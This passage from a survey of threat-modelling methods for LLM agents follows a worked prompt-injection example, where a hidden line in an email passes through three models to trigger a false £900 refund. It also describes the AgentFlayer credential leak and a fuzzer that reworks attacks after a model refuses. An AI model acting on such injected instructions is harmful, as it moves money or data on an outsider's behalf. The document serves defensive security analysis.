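OWASP's guide to agent threats relies on a reference diagram of an agent and a catalogue of threats. It doesn't follow a particular threat-modelling method, because methods can discourage newcomers, but it advises readers to choose one that suits their organisation. OWASP calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE but doesn't require it.

The guide covers several parts of compositional injection, including poisoned memory and confused deputies. It also warns that an agent can combine tools in ways that get around the restrictions on each one. For example, the agent might fetch private data with one tool and then include it in a response that the wrong person can see.

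OWASP's advice on confused deputies is harder to apply when a request passes through several components. It recommends checking whether the user who submits a prompt is authorised to request the action. In the refund application, the refund agent's prompt comes from the triage model, which is allowed to submit tickets. The check works only if the application records which customer each ticket came from.

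OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the catalogue to systems with several agents, so the analysis includes messages between agents. The catalogue gives analysts a shared name for a threat once they have found it. Schneider uses a later OWASP list in the same way, and calls such a list a checklist when it is used without a map of the system.

### NCC Group treats the model as an attacker

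*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, February 2024), a post for the security company NCC Group, changes an assumption about the model instead of adding categories. It argues that designers should treat language models as potential threat actors, meaning attackers, and calls this approach Models-As-Threat-Actors (MATA). If a model reads untrusted data, the designer should give it access only to what an attacker could safely have.

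Brauchler (2025) turned this into a procedure in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk for NCC Group at the Black Hat security conference. The analyst replaces every model in the design with an attacker and works out what harm would follow. A more precise version replaces only the models that receive untrusted data.

The precise version works well on the refund application:

1. The mail reader reads a stranger's email, so the analyst assumes that an attacker writes the summary.
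2. The triage model reads that summary, so the attacker also writes the ticket.
3. The refund agent reads the ticket, so the attacker also writes the call to the payment tool.
4. The payment tool accepts calls from the refund agent, so the attacker can take the shop's money.

The analyst doesn't have to guess the hidden text's wording or whether each model would follow it. This procedure passes all four tests, as long as the analyst follows the path through databases and memory as well as direct messages.

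Brauchler's talk supports this with the rule of the least trusted input, described earlier, and applies it even to models that check for attacks.

The talk also recommends a table that compares sources, which supply a model's input, with sinks, which use its output. For the shop, the cell for the customer's email and the payment tool would contain the false refund. The table makes the path from an outsider to the money hard to overlook, but it doesn't show which hop is the best place for a check.

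The simpler version of MATA, which replaces every model, produces too many warnings. It would flag a refund agent that read only instructions from authorised staff just as it would flag one that read strangers' emails, because both could call the payment tool. A designer might ignore the results. The precise version avoids this but requires an accurate record of where each model's input comes from.

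Knowing about the path also doesn't make it easy to close. One of Brauchler's remedies is to run each action with the permissions of the user who requested it. As with Willison and Bista's rule of thumb, the shop would first have to pass the customer's identity along with the summary and the ticket, separately from the text that the models can change.

NCC Group bases the method on its work for clients. Brauchler says the team surveyed dozens of AI applications and exploited their common weaknesses, and NCC Group says its design patterns have worked in real deployments. This is more practical experience than the other proposals report, but it comes from a company that sells security assessments. None of these sources reports a controlled comparison, in which two groups of analysts apply different methods to the same diagrams to see how many known attack paths each group finds.

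### The case for keeping STRIDE

None of these proposals shows that STRIDE needs more than its six categories. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, applies ordinary STRIDE to several LLM systems. For an agent that follows a hidden instruction in an email and runs harmful code, it lists tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. It also uses the existing categories to describe an attack on an application that retrieves malicious content from the web. In the email example, however, the same agent read the text and acted on it.

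Security teams also have practical reasons to keep STRIDE, since they already know it and it works on the databases, payment tools and logins that surround the models. Schneider recommends keeping it for those parts and adding a method that follows attacks across the system. Even nccdavid concludes that AI systems don't necessarily need new security practices and that analysts can probably use existing threat modelling without major changes.

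OWASP partly disagrees. Its guide says that STRIDE comes from traditional security and that analysts must expand it or map it to AI weaknesses. This is a good reason to train analysts and give them examples. An analyst who thinks of tampering only as an intruder editing a file won't consider that a sentence in an email could change what a payment system does. A new category might be the easiest way to remind such an analyst, even if it is logically redundant.

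For compositional injection, the diagram and its assumptions seem to matter more than the number of categories. A team could keep STRIDE and make three changes:

- examine every flow into or out of a model, even when both ends are inside the same trust boundary
- label each model's output with its least trusted input, and keep the label when the output goes into a database or memory
- for each flow, consider whether the least trusted source could use it to gain the receiver's permissions

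These changes combine the flow-by-flow version of STRIDE with NCC Group's assumption about models. They are easy to apply to the refund application, which has five flows in a line. They take much longer to apply when agents can call each other in any order, because a message may return to a component the analyst has already checked and lower the trust level of everything that follows.

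## Threat modelling by tracing whole paths

Other methods examine a whole route, from text that an outsider can write to an action with real consequences, rather than checking a diagram flow by flow. Some automate the search for such routes. The methods may work from accounts of past attacks, an application's source code, a running copy of the application, or a list of the tools an agent can use.

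### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain divides an attack into stages so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. Lockheed Martin, a defence company, published its Cyber Kill Chain in 2011, and Brodt and colleagues adapted the idea to attacks that begin with a prompt. They moved the reconnaissance stage, which a conventional attacker carries out before breaking in, to after the injection, when the injected text gets the model to reveal which files and tools it can reach.

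Their version has seven stages. The refund attack needs only some of them:

| Stage | What happens | In the refund attack |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters a model's context | The mail reader reads the hidden line |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak makes the model do something it would normally refuse | Not needed |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text uses the model to find out what it can reach | Not needed |
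| Persistence | The text survives in memory or stored data | The request waits in the ticket database |
| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | Absent |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications, users or devices | The request passes from the mail reader to the triage model and on to the refund agent |
| Actions on objective | The attacker achieves the goal | The payment tool sends £900 |

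Privilege escalation here means only jailbreaking, so it differs from STRIDE's elevation of privilege. Brodt and colleagues accept that injection alone may be enough when the model would carry out the request anyway, as the refund agent would. The attacker gains authority during lateral movement, when the request reaches a model that can make payments.

Lateral movement is also the stage of the kill chain where compositional injection appears. It includes one agent triggering another in the same application, and pipelines in which one model's output becomes another's input, but it is broader than that. Brodt and colleagues found lateral movement in 11 of the 36 attacks and studies they analysed, and in four of the 11 it consisted of abusing permissions. For example, a calendar invitation made Google's assistant open Zoom and stream video of the user. They classify only one attack, AgentFlayer,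 as movement through a pipeline. It began with a ticket in Jira, a project-tracking service, and ended with the coding agent Cursor leaking credentials.

The attacks in the collection grew longer over time. None of the three from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with 7 of 12 from 2024 and 15 of 21 from 2025 and January 2026. That makes 22 attacks with four or more stages, although the paper's abstract gives at least 21 and its introduction at least 15. Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases, so the trend may partly reflect which attacks researchers chose to publish. The number of stages is also a poor measure of harm, since the refund attack has at most four and still loses the shop money.

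A kill chain describes how an attack unfolds, but it doesn't list the flows in a particular system. An analyst at the shop would know to look for lateral movement but still need a diagram to find the ticket that carries it. The kill chain is more useful for choosing defences once the analyst has found a path. Brodt and colleagues found only three kinds of defence against lateral movement: detecting text that copies itself, limiting the tools available at each step, and isolating sensitive data from the model. None fits the refund attack well, because the hidden line doesn't tell any model to copy it, the refund agent needs its payment tool, and the attack doesn't steal data.

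### Taint analysis across model calls

Taint analysis follows data through a program's source code. The analyst marks the sources, where outside data enters, and the sinks, which are operations that could do harm, such as running a command. A tool then traces the code between them, applying a propagation rule at each step to determine whether the output keeps the input's taint label. In the refund application, the email is a source and the payment call is a sink.

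The rule is usually simple for ordinary code. Joining two pieces of text produces a result that contains both, so the label stays. In *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026) explain why no such rule works for a model call. Depending on the prompt, the same customer message could come back as a translation, a sentiment score from 1 to 5, or program code. The analysis tool can't trace the message through the model. A tool that always drops the label after a model call misses attacks, and one that always keeps it raises many false alarms.

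Xu and colleagues therefore classify model calls by how much of the input survives. The examples here apply their five levels to the refund shop:

| Level | What happens to the input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical preservation | The model copies its words | The account number appears unchanged in the ticket |
| Semantic preservation | The model keeps the meaning but changes the words | "My kettle came late" becomes "delivery delay" |
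| Compression | The model keeps the main points | A long email becomes a two-line summary |
| Signal extraction | The model reduces it to a decision, score or category | A complaint becomes "refund: yes" |
| Blocked or absent | The model ignores it, refuses, or can't use it | A greeting has no effect on the ticket |

They also record the form of the output: ordinary language, structured data, or something executable, such as code or a database query. A paraphrase that is harmless when displayed on a screen can be dangerous when inserted into a query. Combining the level and the form gives 24 labels, and one input can have several.

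To see how often each label applies, Xu and colleagues collected 4,154 Python files that call LLMs. They had a model reconstruct each prompt with plausible values and generate a response, which gave 9,083 pairs of inputs and outputs. A model also labelled the pairs, and on a sample of 200 its labels agreed well with those of two human reviewers (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). In 15.4% of the pairs, at least one label was from the group for inputs that the model ignored, refused or couldn't use. The rule of the least trusted input would still mark those outputs as untrusted, so using the labels could reduce false alarms.

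The main accuracy test used 62 files that contained a dangerous sink. Three reviewers examined 353 pairs, each made up of one input and one sink, and judged whether an attacker who controlled the input could influence what reached the sink. They answered yes for 110. Xu and colleagues then compared five ways of predicting those answers. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were real, and recall is the share of real pairs that the method flagged:

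| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that every input gets through | 31.2% | 100% |
| Use the labels alone | 34.6% | 98.2% |
| Have a model read the code, prompt and output | 75.9% | 80.0% |
| Give that model the labels as well | 89.7% | 70.9% |
| Filter with the labels, then have a model read only the code | 98.0% | 87.3% |

The last method had the best combined score, an F1 of 92.3%. However, the labels ruled out only 41 of the 353 pairs, two of them wrongly, so the model that read the code sorted most of them. Xu and colleagues don't report how well that model did without the label filter, so it is unclear how much the labels contributed.

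The labels also describe what models did with plausible, ordinary text. An injected instruction might make a model use a field that it normally ignores, and the filter would then hide the attack. A smaller test used six real injection problems from the agent OpenClaw. The method correctly classified the code before and after each fix in all 12 cases. But the labels appear to record whether the injection worked in each case, so a perfect score is unsurprising.

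For the refund application, an analyst would have to add the payment tool to the list of sinks, since the study covered only conventional ones such as running code or querying a database. The chain of three models would be a bigger problem because the best method missed 14 real pairs, and in 12 of these the model failed to follow an indirect route, such as one through a software framework or a multi-step pipeline.

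The results for individual labels could also mislead the shop, where a summary leads to a payment. Only 1 of 43 inputs that a model had summarised reached a sink, compared with 4 of 11 that it had reduced to a yes or no. This is probably because programs often act on a yes or no but display a summary for someone to read.

### ChainFuzzer

Taint analysis predicts that a path exists. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, test whether an attack can actually travel along it. Their program is a fuzzer, which runs software with many test inputs to make it fail, and it uses the source code of an agent's tools to decide what to try. It works as follows:

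1. It searches the tools' code for dangerous operations and keeps the tools whose inputs can reach one. It looks for five kinds: running commands, running code, sending requests to internal addresses, querying databases, and filling in web templates.
2. It works backwards from each of these tools to others that could supply its input, either directly or through a file or database record. A language model discards chains that no realistic task would use.
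3. A model writes a user request that should make the agent run the chain. If the agent does something else, the fuzzer compares its actions with the intended chain and revises the request until it works five times in a row.
4. The fuzzer puts a test attack in the user's request or in outside content, and checks whether it takes effect at the dangerous operation. If the agent's model blocks the attack, the fuzzer changes its form and tries again.

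Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 popular open-source agent applications, including AutoGPT, LangChain and OpenClaw, with GPT-5.1 as the agents' model:

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools | 998 |
| Tools with a dangerous operation that their input could reach | 199 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Chains that the agents could run reliably | 2,213 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 365 |
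| Vulnerabilities that needed more than one tool | 302 |
| Vulnerabilities triggered through outside content | 140 |

The vulnerabilities affected 19 of the 20 applications. The whole test took 68 hours and 120.8 million tokens, or about 3.4 hours and 6 million tokens per application. On average, the first vulnerability appeared after about 19 minutes.

When the team turned off the search for chains, ChainFuzzer found 63 vulnerabilities instead of 365, which matches the number that needed only one tool. Testing tools one at a time would therefore have missed most of what ChainFuzzer found.

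Not all of these vulnerabilities involve compositional injection. In 225 of them, the attacker was the user. Wu and colleagues don't say how many of the other 140 needed several tools, but at least 77 must have, because only 63 vulnerabilities in total needed a single tool.

The tests show that a chain can work, but not that it would work in normal use. The fuzzer writes a request that leads the agent through the chain step by step, whereas an attacker who controls only a web page has to wait for a user to make a suitable request. The fuzzer also keeps trying after a refusal. On a sample of 100 confirmed vulnerabilities, the original test attack succeeded in 18.2% of attempts and the altered versions in 88.6%. Those rates exclude chains where the fuzzer never succeeded.

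Wu and colleagues checked 200 candidate chains by hand and found that 183, or 91.5%, were genuine. They didn't measure how many real chains the search missed, so an application that passes the test could still be vulnerable.

ChainFuzzer as tested would miss the kettle refund, because payments aren't among its five dangerous operations. Adding them would be easy, but detecting a successful attack would be harder. A request to an internal address is suspicious whoever caused it, but a £900 refund may be correct, so the fuzzer would have to check it against the order records. It would also have to follow text between separate models as well as between one agent's tools.

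### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, proposed toxic flow analysis, a quicker check that doesn't require running attacks. An agent can use its tools in any combination, and 20 tools have more than a million possible subsets, so the analysis labels each tool and looks for dangerous sequences of labels. The labels record how far to trust the content a tool brings in, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. An agent with untrusted content, private data and a way to communicate externally has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

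Snyk gives an example that resembles AgentFlayer. A coding agent reads Jira tickets that an outsider may have written, has access to files, and can make web requests. An instruction in a ticket could make the agent put private data into a web address that the attacker controls. The same weakness would exist if the agent read public code changes instead of Jira tickets, or had access to a database instead of files. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* explains that code scans and access reviews would usually miss this weakness because they check each tool separately.

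Snyk's scanner, Agent Scan, began as Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan. According to Snyk, it finds the agents on a computer, starts their MCP servers and collects the descriptions of their tools. It sends the tools' names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis. Snyk uses AI classifiers to label tools as destructive, sensitive or public. An early version of the scanner could warn of two kinds of toxic flow, those that leak data and those that end in a destructive action.

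This takes little work, but the labels can only be as accurate as the descriptions. The publisher of a malicious server writes its description and has an incentive to make the tool look harmless. Starting the server also runs its code, so Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar servers in an isolated environment.

A team can also do the labelling by hand. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* has a table that applies the three trifecta properties to each place where the company's agents run. For example, agents in its remote pipelines can read whatever the user who started them can read, within one top-level group of projects. A table like this can account for permissions that a tool's description doesn't mention.

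Invariant Labs published no accuracy figures with its method. The method could raise many false alarms, as the automatic check of skill pairs described earlier did, because many useful agents read outside text and can send messages. *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026), by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, calls it a primary technique for examining agents but lists it under "Assess", the category for techniques worth exploring.

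The refund agent reads tickets from the shop's own database, so an analyst who labelled that database as trusted would find no toxic flow. The scanner could flag the combination of untrusted text and a destructive tool if the same agent read the shop's emails and paid its refunds. In this design, the analyst would have to carry the email's untrusted label through two other models to find the attack, and an inventory of one agent's tools doesn't contain the information needed to do that.

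### How the methods compare

None of these studies applies several methods to the same system and counts the attack paths each one finds. Wu and colleagues compare ChainFuzzer with reduced versions of itself, and Xu and colleagues compare five ways of using their labels and a code-reading model. OpenClaw comes closest to a shared test, since both teams and the STRIDE-based audit described earlier used it. But the audit counted published flaws, Xu and colleagues examined six injection problems, and Wu and colleagues combined OpenClaw's results with those from 19 other applications. Nobody has reported which of those flaws all three methods would find.

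The scores in the table therefore come from analysing how each method works, using the four tests from the discussion of system diagrams. "Partly" means the method covers only some cases or leaves the step to the analyst.

| Method | Internal flows | Output trust | Whole path | Final authority | Work required | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE by element | Partly | No | No | Yes | A diagram and a long checklist | First design |
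| STRIDE by flow | Yes, if the analyst examines every flow | No | No | Yes | A diagram and a review of each flow | First design |
| Attack trees | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Well-chosen goals and expert judgement | First design |
| MAESTRO | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Seven lists of threats, plus those that cross layers | First design |
| NCC Group's models as attackers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | An accurate record of each model's inputs | First design |
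| Promptware kill chain | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | A known or imagined attack to divide into stages | First design, or after an incident |
| Taint analysis across model calls | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Source code, a list of sinks, and labels for each call | Once code exists |
| ChainFuzzer | Partly | Partly | Yes, between tools | Partly | Source code, a running agent, and several hours per application | Working prototype |
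| Toxic flow analysis | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Tool labels, from a scanner or by hand | Once the team has chosen the tools |

NCC Group's procedure is the only one to pass all four tests, but it also reports paths that a particular model might resist or that the surrounding code might block. The later methods can help sort those reports. Taint analysis can indicate whether the code connects a model's output to the dangerous action, and ChainFuzzer can supply a working example that a developer can reproduce. If ChainFuzzer finds nothing, the team should still keep the path on its list, because another wording might succeed or the next version of the model might behave differently.
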